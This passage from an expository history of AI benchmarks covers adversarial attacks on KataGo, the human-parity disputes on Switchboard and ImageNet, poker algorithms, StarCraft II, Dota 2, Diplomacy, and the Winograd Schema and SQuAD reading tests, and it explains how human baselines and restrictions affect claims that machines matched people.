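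In 2022 Wang, Gleave and colleagues began to test this on KataGo, a free program that learns by self-play and is stronger than any human. They trained a second program solely to beat it and reported the results in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). The attacker won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then surrounded the ring. KataGo treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The same method worked against other superhuman programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

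KataGo's developers responded by adding positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested that defence and two others by training new attackers against each. The attackers won 91 percent of games against the retrained KataGo, 81 percent against a version that had gone through repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and 78 percent against a program built on a different kind of neural network. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring.

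These results do not change when the wait ended, because AlphaGo beat Lee and Ke under the conditions professionals accept when they play each other. They do limit what the matches prove. Lee and Ke played a total of eight games against AlphaGo, too few to search for such a weakness, and DeepMind never released the program for others to try. If a Go program must also withstand opponents who are free to study it, the challenge was still open in 2024, 56 years after Zobrist's program.

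## Speech and image recognition, 1971 to 2017

Speech and image recognition have no head-to-head matches like those in chess and Go, so researchers score a machine against an answer key that people wrote, then score other people against the same key. The machine's score is clear, but the human baseline can be disputed. Microsoft and IBM measured it on the same telephone calls in 2016 and 2017, and disagreed about whether machines had caught up.

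### The 1971 speech programme

In 1971 a study group recommended a five-year research programme on speech understanding, which DARPA then funded. The group's chairman was Allen Newell, who had helped to write Simon's chess forecast. The group set engineering targets and did not compare them with human performance. According to Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* (1977), a system had to accept connected speech, without pauses between words, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It needed a vocabulary of 1,000 words and had to misunderstand fewer than one sentence in ten.

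Harpy, a system from Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University, met the targets in September 1976. It handled 1,011 words with a semantic error rate of 5 percent and ran about ten times faster than the targets required. Reddy called this one of the few five-year predictions in AI to come true on time and within budget.

Harpy benefited greatly from its narrow task, which was to answer requests for documents, in an artificial grammar, from five speakers. It stored every permitted sentence in one network of sounds and searched for the path that best matched the recording, keeping only the most promising paths at each step. In a separate test on strings of digits, its error rate was 2 percent with templates for each speaker's voice, 7 percent without them, and up to 11 percent over the telephone.

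### Switchboard and word error rate

The next challenge was recognizing ordinary conversation. In 1990 and 1991, with funding from DARPA, Texas Instruments recorded about 2,400 telephone calls among 543 Americans for a collection called Switchboard. An automatic operator answered a caller, phoned a second person, suggested a topic and recorded each side separately (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993, *Switchboard-1 Release 2*). Switchboard had no target score, but researchers came to treat human accuracy as the goal.

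They measure accuracy by word error rate. A program lines up the machine's transcript with the answer key and counts the substituted words S, the deleted words D and the inserted words I. It then divides the total by N, the number of words in the key:

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Suppose a caller says "I think it was a really good movie last night" and the machine writes "I think was a really good movie the last nine". The machine deleted "it", inserted "the" and substituted "nine" for "night", which makes three errors in ten words, or 30 percent. All errors count equally, whether or not they change the meaning.

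By this measure, the first systems got about 67 percent of Switchboard wrong, and a strong one in the mid-1990s got 43 percent wrong. Lippmann (1997), in *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, put the human error rate at 4 percent. He also described an experiment showing that spontaneous speech made the task so hard. Speakers held a conversation and later read a transcript of it aloud. The machine's error rate was 52.6 percent on the conversation and 28.8 percent on the reading, although the words were the same.

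### From hidden Markov models to deep networks

Most recognisers of this period chose the word sequence W that, given the recorded sound X, made this product largest:

P(X | W) × P(W)

The first factor is how likely those words are to produce that sound, and the second is how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose the sound fits "them" slightly better than "him" (0.5 against 0.4), but the earlier words make "him" three times as likely (0.03 against 0.01). Multiplying the two factors gives 0.005 for "them" and 0.012 for "him", so the program writes "him".

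A hidden Markov model supplies the first factor. It treats speech as a chain of unobserved states, such as the beginning, middle and end of a vowel. The program learns from transcribed recordings how likely each state is to produce a given slice of sound and to lead to the next state. Many linguists doubted this approach because no natural language works like this kind of chain. Huang, Baker and Reddy reply in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that the model only has to be a useful approximation.

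With more data and careful engineering, these systems reached 19.3 percent in 2000 and 15.2 percent in 2004, according to Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*. Progress then stalled at around 15 percent. (The earliest figures come from different test calls, so only the broad trend is comparable.)

Deep neural networks, which have many layers, ended the stall. From about 2011, researchers used them instead of the older statistical formulas to match slices of sound to states, and several groups easily reached error rates of 12 to 14 percent. IBM's team reached 8.0 percent in 2015. It trained its system on about 2,000 hours of calls, combined networks of different designs, and also used neural networks to predict likely words.

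### Microsoft's claim and IBM's reply

In October 2016 Microsoft's researchers announced that their system had matched professional transcribers at transcribing conversation. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported an error rate of 5.8 percent for the system and 5.9 percent for the transcribers. The difference is about 21 words in a test of 21,400, which is not statistically significant.

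Xiong and colleagues measured the human error rate themselves because they had traced the usual figure of 4 percent to a "personal communication" with no data behind it. Microsoft sent recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team added the test calls without telling the transcribers. The result is therefore an error rate for professionals doing routine work. One person typed each call and a second corrected it. They heard the same short clips as the machine, without the other side of the conversation.

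IBM tested how accurately people could transcribe speech if they took more care. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines*, Saon, Kurata and colleagues (2017) had three selected transcribers listen to each passage several times, and a senior colleague checked their work. The best transcriber had an error rate of 5.1 percent. IBM's machine had a rate of 5.5 percent, which beat Microsoft's, but IBM's team concluded that machines had not yet reached parity with people. Choosing the best of three transcribers after seeing their scores slightly overstates human accuracy, but the three averaged 5.3 percent, which was still better than both machines.

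The two companies' results differed far more on CallHome, the other half of the test, in which friends and relatives talk freely. Microsoft measured error rates of 11.3 percent for people and 11.0 percent for its machine. IBM measured 6.8 percent for its best transcriber and 10.3 percent for its machine. Stolcke and Droppo (2017), in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*, suggest that IBM's transcribers did better because they could hear the whole conversation.

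IBM's team also pointed out that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers appeared in the training data, so machines might have memorised their voices. Stolcke and Droppo, who worked at Microsoft, checked this and found that their machine did worse on the other four speakers, with an error rate of 7.5 percent against 5.9 percent. But the human transcribers, who had not trained on anyone's voice, did worse on those four by almost the same amount, so the four were probably just harder to understand.

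*The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System* (Xiong, Wu et al., August 2017) reported a word error rate of 5.1 percent on Switchboard, matching IBM's best human transcriber. The table shows when machines reached each human baseline. Its first row comes from an earlier study of similar calls, in which people transcribing quickly disagreed on 9.6 percent of words.

| Human baseline | Human error rate | First machine result to reach it |
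|---|---|---|
| Quick transcription of similar calls | 9.6% | 8.0%, May 2015 |
| Switchboard, Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 5.8%, October 2016 |
| Switchboard, IBM's best transcriber | 5.1% | 5.1%, August 2017 |
| Switchboard, the older estimate | 4% | None by June 2022 (record 4.3%) |
| CallHome, Microsoft's transcribers | 11.3% | 11.0%, October 2016 |
| CallHome, IBM's best transcriber | 6.8% | None by March 2017 (record 10.3%) |

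Switchboard therefore stood for about 24 years from its release if Microsoft's baseline is right, and ten months longer if IBM's is. The accuracy of a forecast that IBM's team made in May 2015 also depends on the baseline. The team extrapolated from past progress and expected machines to reach human accuracy within a decade. Machines took 17 months by Microsoft's baseline and 27 by IBM's. But the team was using the 4 percent figure for human error, and seven years later the lowest published error rate was still slightly above it.

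### Mistakes in the answer key

Some of the remaining errors were mistakes in the human-written reference transcripts used for scoring. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to correct these transcripts and changed some scoring rules. The official software, for example, always expanded "I'm" to "I am", so one mistake could count as two. They also removed hesitations and murmurs such as "uh-huh" from the machines' transcripts before scoring. These changes cut the measured error rate of IBM's record-holding system from the published 4.3 percent to 2.3 percent. The two best commercial transcription services scored 4.3 and 4.8 percent against the corrected transcripts.

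By that measure the machine made about half as many errors as the professionals. But it had some advantages, since it received the calls already cut into utterances and its developers had tuned it on the test set. The correction of two percentage points is more than twice the gap between the human scores that Microsoft and IBM had disputed.

### Noise, accents and several speakers

Parity on Switchboard does not establish parity in other conditions, such as background noise. Lippmann describes a test from the 1990s in which people and machines transcribed newspaper sentences over car noise. At the loudest noise level, people got about 1 percent of words wrong, a machine that had adapted to the noise got 12.8 percent wrong, and machines without adaptation got more than 40 percent wrong.

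Even Microsoft's 2016 system, which assumed one person at each end of the line, struggled with additional speakers. When a second person joined in on two of the CallHome calls, the system got 37.5 and 64.7 percent of their words wrong. Scoring also becomes less reliable when people talk at once, because software may merge their words into the answer key in the wrong order.

Accents also make the human baseline uncertain. *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (2025) notes that non-native speech may be harder for human transcribers too, and that the only standard for judging a transcript of conversation is another transcript made by people. It gives a human error rate as low as 5.8 percent, but that was the error rate of Microsoft's machine, not its transcribers.

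### ImageNet

ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by the objects they show, appeared in 2009. In a yearly contest that began in 2010, programs had to sort images into 1,000 categories. They could make five guesses per image and were marked correct if any guess was right.

The best program in 2010 got 28.2 percent of the images wrong. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, cut this to 15.3 percent. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which learns small filters from labelled examples, slides them across an image to detect simple patterns, and combines these into larger ones layer by layer. In 2015 a 152-layer network called ResNet reached 4.5 percent. Its shortcut connections let signals skip layers, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Microsoft and IBM used versions of ResNet in the speech systems they tested in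 2016 and 2017.

The human baselines for ImageNet are based on very few people. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (AI Impacts, 2020) reports the error rates of five staff members and friends who took the test without training or a time limit. AlexNet beat their median error rate of 19 percent, but not the 11 percent achieved by the best of them.

The contest's organisers produced the trained human baseline. Two annotators learned the categories, and the better one practised on a few hundred images, then labelled 1,500 from the test set and got 5.1 percent wrong. ResNet's lead equals about nine images in 1,500, which is within the sample's margin of error of about one percentage point, or 15 images. ResNet's score also came from a different set of images. The year 2015 is a reasonable date for the crossing, but the evidence does not show that ResNet was better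 than this one annotator.

AI Impacts concludes that image classification took more than 14 years to match an untrained person and another three to match a trained one. It counts from LeNet, an early convolutional network from 1998, because it did not know when the first successful systems appeared. Later starting points give much shorter waits.

| Clock starts at | Date | Years to untrained level, 2012 | Years to trained level, 2015 |
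|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 1998 | 14 | 17 |
| Pascal VOC, an earlier image contest | 2005 | 7 | 10 |
| Release of ImageNet | 2009 | 3 | 6 |
| First ImageNet contest | 2010 | 2 | 5 |

Few people practise sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, so ImageNet has no champions or ratings, and nobody knows how well a talented specialist would do. Some people transcribe speech professionally, but their error rate falls as they spend more time on each call. Charts that compare benchmarks, such as the one Contextual AI updated in 2023, still show human performance as a single line.

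Disagreement over the human score distorts a waiting time less when machines are improving quickly as they reach the disputed range. On Switchboard, the two companies' human scores were 0.8 points apart, and machines crossed most of that range in ten months. On CallHome, the scores were 4.5 points apart, and by March 2017 the best machine had crossed less than a quarter of that range.

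## Poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy, 1998 to 2022

Programs reached professional or strong human level in poker, StarCraft II, Dota 2 and Diplomacy between 2008 and 2022, mostly in restricted versions of the games. Unlike chess, checkers and Go, all four games hide some information from players. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, and StarCraft II and Dota 2 players see only the parts of the map near their own side's units and buildings. Diplomacy players negotiate in private and then move at the same time.

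### What hidden information changes

A very small poker game shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob each put one chip in the pot. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and Bob can't see it. She can check, which ends the hand, or bet another chip. If she bets, Bob can fold and lose his chip, or call by adding a second chip. If nobody folds, Alice wins with a high card and loses with a low one.

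If Alice bets only her high cards, Bob can fold to every bet and she breaks even. If she bets every card, he can call every time and she also breaks even. Her best plan is to bet every high card and bluff with one low card in three. Three quarters of her bets then come from high cards, so whether Bob calls or folds, he loses an average of one chip per bet and Alice wins an average of a third of a chip per hand. Bob's best reply is to call two bets in three, which makes bluffing with a low card worth as much to her as checking.

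These two plans form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can do better by changing their plan while the other keeps theirs. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who uses an equilibrium strategy and takes both seats equally often cannot lose on average.

The value of calling depends on how often Alice bets low cards, which in turn depends on how often Bob calls. Bob therefore cannot work it out from the cards and chips in front of him, the way a chess program can work out the value of a position from the board. A poker program has to consider hands its opponent might have held but doesn't. It also has to choose some moves at random, because an opponent can exploit a predictable bluffer.

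### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published the standard method for finding such strategies, counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in 2007. The program plays against itself for many rounds and keeps a record of how much better each alternative would have done. It works in five steps:

1. Group together the positions that a player cannot tell apart. Each group is an information set. For Bob, "Alice has bet" is one information set containing two positions, one for each card.
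2. Calculate the counterfactual value v(I, a) of each action a at each information set I. This is the average result of taking the action, with each position weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's choices would lead there.
3. Add up the regret for each action over all T rounds so far, where v(I) is the value of the player's current mix of actions:

   Rᵀ(I, a) = Σₜ [vₜ(I, a) − vₜ(I)]

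4. In the next round, choose actions in proportion to their positive regrets, or at random if none is positive.
5. At the end, use the average of the strategies from all rounds, not the last one.

The weights in step 2 leave out the player's own choices. This lets the program keep learning about situations its current strategy rarely reaches, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026).

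Suppose Alice always bets her high cards, and the other choices start at 50 percent. In the first round, bluffing with a low card wins one chip half the time and loses two chips half the time, for an average of −0.5. Checking gives −1, and her current mix of bluffing and checking averages −0.75. Bluffing therefore does 0.25 better than her mix, and checking does 0.25 worse. She has a low card in half of all hands, so her regrets are half those differences, +0.125 for bluffing and −0.125 for checking. The table continues the calculation.

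| Round | Alice bluffs | Bob calls | Alice's total regret: bluff, check | Bob's total regret: call, fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | +0.125, −0.125 | +0.125, −0.125 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | +0.125, +0.375 | +0.125, −1.125 |
| 3 | 25% | 100% | −0.25, +0.5 | +0.125, −1 |
| 4 | 0% | 100% | −0.75, +0.5 | +0.125, −0.5 |

By round 8, Alice never bluffs and Bob always folds. Bluffing then becomes profitable, so the cycle repeats. The strategies keep swinging, but their averages approach the equilibrium, in which Alice bluffs one time in three and Bob calls two times in three.

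Two results explain why this also works in large games. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) gives Zinkevich's theorem that a player's regret over the whole game is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate information sets. The program can therefore reduce regret at each decision separately. *Reduced Space and Faster Convergence in Imperfect-Information Games via Regret-Based Pruning* (2016) explains that if both players' average regret is at most ε, their average strategies are within 2ε of an equilibrium.

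A later version, CFR+, resets negative regrets to zero after every round. In the example, Alice stops bluffing in round 4, but Bob's large negative regret for folding keeps him calling every bet until round 7. With CFR+, he begins to fold in round 4.

### Poker

Darse Billings, a computer science student at the University of Alberta, began studying computer poker in the mid-1990s and wrote a report, *Computer Poker*, in August 1995. Peterson (1998), in *Playing Your Cards Right*, reports that Billings found very little earlier work. Billings did not produce a working program, but he learned enough to become a professional player.

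Billings, Papp and colleagues publicly declared poker a challenge for AI in June 1998. Their paper, *Poker as a Testbed for Machine Intelligence Research*, argued that success in chess and checkers had led researchers to overlook games that were better tests of decision-making. Jonathan Schaeffer, whose program Chinook had taken the checkers title, was one of the four authors. The natural standard of success was to beat the best human players, as checkers and chess programs had just done.

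Most later work used Texas hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with five shared ones and bets in four rounds. In the limit version, bet sizes are fixed, and the two-player game has just under 10¹⁴ decision points. In the no-limit version, players can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the two-player game has more than 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. Researchers measure winnings per hand in thousandths of a big blind, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 50 of these units a sizable margin, and a player who folds every hand loses 750.

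Alberta's program Polaris beat a team of professionals at two-player limit hold'em in 2008, ten years after the declaration. In 2015 another Alberta program, Cepheus, essentially solved that game. A perfect opponent would win less than one unit per hand against it.

Programmers first tried to simplify no-limit poker by treating similar hands and similar bets as identical. They solved the resulting game of about 10¹⁴ situations and translated the answers back to the full game, but this lost too much detail. Claudico, a program of this kind, lost to professionals in 2015 by 91 units per hand over 80,000 hands. *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) reports a test that searched for weaknesses in four similar programs. All four could lose more than 3,000 units per hand, over four times as much as a player who always folds.

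Their own program, DeepStack, works out a new strategy at every decision. It keeps only two lists, which hold the probability that it would have each possible hand after its actions so far, and how much the opponent could expect to win with each hand. It runs CFR on the next few actions, and a neural network estimates the values beyond them. The network learned from 11 million randomly generated poker situations. If its error is below ε and CFR runs for T rounds, a perfect opponent can win less than

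k₁ε + k₂/√T

where k₁ and k₂ are constants for the game. To play at human speed, though, DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes, and the guarantee no longer holds.

In November and December 2016, 33 professionals from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won by 492 units per hand, or 486 after a correction for luck. Only 11 players finished the 3,000 hands requested. DeepStack beat those 11 by 394 units per hand overall, and its margin was statistically significant against ten of them. But the players were not necessarily specialists in the two-player game, and only the top three received prizes, the largest being 5,000 Canadian dollars.

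Libratus, by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, faced stronger opponents than DeepStack did. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands against four specialists in two-player no-limit hold'em and won by 147 units per hand. The margin was smaller than DeepStack's, but the result is better evidence that a machine had surpassed the best human players. The waiting time is nearly the same whichever match is used, because the two ended seven weeks apart.

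In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em, winning an average of about 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand over 10,000 hands against five of them at a time. An equilibrium strategy does not guarantee against losses with more than two players, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength came from its results in play rather than from theory. This result is the closest match to the 1998 declaration, which described poker as a game with "multiple competing agents".

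### StarCraft II

When DeepMind and Blizzard released their StarCraft II research tools in August 2017, learning programs could barely play the game. Vinyals and colleagues tested neural networks that learned by trial and error. The networks reached novice level on small practice tasks but made no significant progress in the full game, where a player has roughly 100 million possible actions at any moment.

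AlphaStar first learned to imitate people. The final version trained on 971,000 recorded games, and imitation alone put it above 84 percent of ranked players. It then improved by playing against its own past and present versions in a league. Some StarCraft strategies beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and ordinary self-play can get stuck going around it. The league therefore also included "exploiters", trained only to find weaknesses in the main players or the whole league. Training against a mixture of past opponents serves a similar purpose to averaging in CFR. The league produced almost 900 players in 44 days.

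The earlier version that beat Komincz 5–0 in December 2018 had already beaten another professional, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, by the same score. Both matches used one map and one of the game's three races, which was not the race Wünsch played professionally.

DeepMind reported that AlphaStar had averaged 277 actions a minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch. Five days later it added that Wünsch's figure included rapid-fire key presses, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. These bursts matter more than the average because a few seconds of precise control can decide a battle. Korzekwa concluded that the complaint about AlphaStar's superhuman speed and accuracy was mostly correct, but that a fair comparison was harder to make than it seemed.

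The other dispute was over whether AlphaStar had won because it could see the whole map without moving a camera. DeepMind argued that it had won through better decisions, because a version that used a camera was almost as strong in internal tests. But that version, after seven days of training, lost to Komincz in its only public game. A reader of *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019) proposed a more accurate headline, with 10–0 for the version that saw the whole map and 0–1 for the one with a camera. A single game is weak evidence, but it was the only public test of DeepMind's argument at the time.

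The version that reached Grandmaster level later in 2019 used a camera and could take at most 22 distinct actions in any five seconds. Wünsch said that it felt fair to play against, though he had advised the project and co-written the paper. AlphaStar's ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835 with the three races. To check their method, Vinyals and colleagues also calculated Wünsch's rating, which came to 6,334. By their formula, the chance that a player rated r₁ beats one rated r₂ is about

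Φ((r₁ − r₂) / 568)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Wünsch would therefore win about 54 percent of games against AlphaStar's best race and 81 percent against its worst. Less than a year earlier, a version with fewer restrictions had beaten him five times in a row. The restrictions probably explain part of this difference, although Wünsch had also been playing an unfamiliar race.

### Dota 2

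In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. OpenAI's program made about 20,000 decisions in a typical 45-minute game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go.

OpenAI began with one-against-one Dota 2. Its program beat leading professionals in August 2017, and OpenAI named the five-against-five game as its next goal. In June 2018 it introduced OpenAI Five, a team of programs, and said it hoped to beat top professionals that August at The International, the game's world championship. OpenAI Five lost both of its games there, one to the Brazilian team paiN Gaming and one to a group of Chinese professionals.

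The program that lost had been training for less than eight weeks. After more training, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, OG, 2–0 on 13 April 2019. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2019) attribute the success mainly to scale. Five copies of one neural network controlled the five heroes and learned by self-play, playing 80 percent of games against the latest version and the rest against older ones. The game and the program kept changing, so the team developed ways to alter the network without restarting training, and used them more than twenty times in ten months. The team then trained a new network from scratch on the final setup, using about a fifth of the computing. The new network won over 98 percent of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

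The match against OG used a reduced form of the game in which both teams chose from 17 of the 117 heroes, the only ones OpenAI Five could play. Two teams can pick ten different heroes from 17 in about 4.9 million ways, but from 117 in about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways, over four billion times as many. The difficulty doesn't grow in proportion, because much of what a program learns about one line-up applies to others. But professional teams also choose and counter unusual line-ups, and OG could do much less of this than usual.

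The organisers also removed items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, not the network, decided which items OpenAI Five bought. The program received everything visible to its team as data at every step, while people had to click around the map to find it. OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average, slightly faster than the typical human visual reaction time of 250 milliseconds.

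From 18 to 21 April, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. It won 99.4 percent of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams, or 99.0 percent excluding the 3,140 games that its opponents abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it, winning 42 games in total. The public games tested it far more widely than the two games against OG, and showed that it was hard but possible to beat within the reduced game.

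### Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players each command a European power before the First World War. They negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time. One player's units can support another's, so players need allies, but promises are not binding and only one player can win outright.

Research on programs that play Diplomacy goes back at least to 1988, when Sarit Kraus and Daniel Lehmann described an agent called Diplomat. In 2002 other researchers created DAIDE, a simple formal language in which programs could propose alliances and moves to each other. Programs progressed faster in a version of the game without messages. One of these programs, SearchBot, ranked in the top 2 percent of players on a Diplomacy website, according to *Human-level full-press Diplomacy (some bare facts)*.

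Self-play is much less reliable in Diplomacy than in two-player games, because a program that trains only with copies of itself may develop habits that no human ally would understand or accept. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, by Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, reports that even without messages, a self-play method that was superhuman in two-player versions of the game did badly with several human players. Pluribus had avoided the problem, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate.

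Their program, Cicero, therefore stays close to human play. When it predicts what a player will do, it assumes that the player wants a good result but also tends to act as people usually do. It repeatedly recalculates the probability π(a) of each action a as

π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

Here τ(a) is how often people choose action a after a similar conversation, Q(a) is the action's expected value, and a larger λ gives human habit more weight. Suppose people choose move X 80 percent of the time and move Y 20 percent, but Y has an expected value 0.1 higher. The formula gives Y a probability of 22 percent with λ = 1, 40 percent with λ = 0.1, and nearly 100 percent with λ = 0.01.

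Cicero uses these predictions to plan moves for itself and for the player it is talking to. A language model trained on messages from about 40,000 human games then writes a message to fit the plan, and filters remove many of the messages that make no sense or reveal too much.

From August to October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know that one of their opponents was a program. Its average score was 25.8 percent, against 12.4 percent for the people. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five. The league allowed only five minutes for each round of negotiation, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect this time pressure helped Cicero's mistakes go unnoticed.

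Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) tested Cicero in another 24 games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, and told the players that a program was taking part. Cicero won 20 of the games. Copies of it filled 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 if every seat had had an equal chance. Cicero also held more territory on average than people who played the same powers.

Cicero was weaker at negotiation. When it suggested a move that a person had not planned, the person adopted it 10.9 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent when another person made the suggestion. Players became good at telling which opponents were programs. In a separate experiment, copies of Cicero played one another using different kinds of messages. Starting as France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, the territories that decide the game, while the best form of communication added only 0.2,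 too little to distinguish from chance. Cicero reached a human level of success at Diplomacy mainly through tactics, although people had chosen the game largely as a test of negotiation.

Later researchers tried to improve on Cicero's play or to use less specialised training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) mentions two such programs: Richelieu, which learns by self-play, and DipLLM, which needs little extra training. The paper also introduces a harness, software that lets any language model play the full game with negotiation by giving it the information and instructions it needs.

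### Waiting times and restrictions

Some restrictions, such as Dota 2's smaller hero pool, make a game easier for the program, while others, such as AlphaStar's camera limit, remove an advantage it has over people. A laboratory that chooses its own restrictions can shorten the wait by holding the match as soon as its program can handle the reduced game. OpenAI Five had never played with all 117 heroes when OpenAI stopped training it, so its wait of under two years applies only to the reduced game.

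In the table, ages and waits are in years. The Dota 2 wait starts in August 2017, when OpenAI named the five-player game as its goal. It would be 0.8 years if counted from the June 2018 announcement. Diplomacy has no single clear declaration, so its row gives two waits, one from the 1988 program and one from DAIDE.

| Game and result | Age of game | Wait from declaration | Restrictions in force |
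|---|---|---|---|
| Limit hold'em: Polaris, 2008 | about 100 | 10 | Two players, fixed bet sizes |
| No-limit hold'em: Libratus, January 2017 | about 100 | 18.6 | Two players, equal chips at the start of every hand |
| No-limit hold'em: Pluribus, 2019 | about 100 | 21 | Six players, equal chips at the start of every hand |
| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, December 2018 | 8 | 1.4 | One race, one map; program saw the whole map without a camera |
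| StarCraft II: AlphaStar, October 2019 | 9 | 2.2 | Four maps; program had a camera and a cap on actions |
| Dota 2: OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 6 | 1.7 | 17 of 117 heroes, some items removed |
| Diplomacy: Cicero, October 2022 | 63 | 34 or 20 | Five-minute negotiations; opponents unaware of the program |

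## Reading and language-understanding tests, 2011 to 2024

In 2011 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, published a language test that people find easy and that he thought no program could pass without common sense. It stood for more than eight years, while the reading and language tests that followed lasted between nine months and about four years. Many of these later tests fell quickly because developers had begun to train programs on large collections of text before training them for a particular test.

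### The Winograd Schema Challenge

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known pair begins with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big," where "it" refers to the trophy. Changing "big" to "small" makes "it" refer to the suitcase. The schemas are named after Terry Winograd, who published a similar pair in 1972.

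In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern argued that the test required common sense. Word order gives no clue because it is the same in both sentences of a pair, and word statistics should not help much because "big" and "small" appear in similar contexts. A program would have to know that an object fails to fit when it is too big or its container is too small. The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so a rule such as "pick the nearest noun" scores 50 percent on average. To pass, a program had to match human accuracy.

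The only formal contest for the Winograd Schema Challenge took place in 2016. Six programs entered, and the best got 58 percent on 60 pronoun problems. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that Vid Kocijan and his co-authors reached 72.5 percent on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019, and that another team reached 90.1 percent that November. People had scored 92.1 percent on about half of these sentences in one study and 86.5 percent on the full set in another, so the November result fell between the two human scores.

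In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the challenge would inspire clever brute-force techniques that did nothing to solve the problem of understanding. Davis and Morgenstern, who helped to create the challenge, also helped to write the 2022 paper, which concludes that Hofstadter was right. They had assumed that because people use common sense to interpret these pronouns, a program would have to do so too. By 2022 they considered the test easy for people and easy to mark, but not an adequate test of common sense.

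### SQuAD

Stanford University researchers released SQuAD, a reading test, in June 2016. Crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks, read paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and wrote 107,785 questions about them (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Every answer is a stretch of text that the worker highlighted in the paragraph.

SQuAD has two scores. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to one in the answer key, ignoring punctuation and articles. F1 gives partial credit. If P is the share of words in the program's answer that are also in the key, and R is the share of words in the key that are also in the program's answer, then

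F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the answer key has "monsoon trough" and a program answers "movement of the monsoon trough". The scoring ignores "the", so two of the program's four remaining words are in the key. Precision is therefore 0.5, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.67, while the exact-match score is 0. Most of the human errors were mismatches of this kind rather than real disagreements about the answer.

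Crowdworkers also provided the human baseline. At least three people answered each test question, and the researchers scored the second person's answer against the others. On version 1.1, which became the standard, people scored 82.3 percent on exact match and 91.2 percent on F1.

According to Stanford University's leaderboard for the SQuAD reading test, a Microsoft program passed the human exact-match score on 3 January 2018 with 82.65 percent, and an Alibaba program did so two days later with 82.44 percent. Fortune's *Computer AI Can Now Read Better Than You Do* (2018) reported Alibaba's claim to be first. The test had 9,533 questions, so Microsoft's program beat the human score by 33 questions and Alibaba's by 13. The test's creator told Full Fact (2018) that even reading tests for elementary schools were harder.

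No program passed the human F1 baseline until 26 September 2018, so SQuAD 1.1 lasted 27 months by F1, compared with 19 by exact match. Scoring one person per question probably understated human ability. When other researchers took a majority vote of three people on a sample of the questions, the human F1 score rose to 92.6 percent. Google's BERT reached 93.2 percent on 5 October, so the stricter baseline would have added only nine days.

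SQuAD 2.0 followed in June 2018 and added 53,775 questions whose accompanying paragraphs do not contain the answer. Crowdworkers wrote each question so that something in its paragraph looked like an answer. For example, one paragraph mentions an unnamed treaty of 1937 and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, and the question asks for the name of the treaty. A program should decline to answer. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) reports a human F1 score of 89.5 percent, based on a majority vote of about five crowdworkers per question. The best program tested scored 66.3 percent, and a program that always declined would have scored 48.9 percent.

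On 20 March 2019, a system built on BERT beat both human scores on SQuAD 2.0, although its lead on F1 was only 0.02 points. The test had lasted nine months, less than half as long as the easier version.

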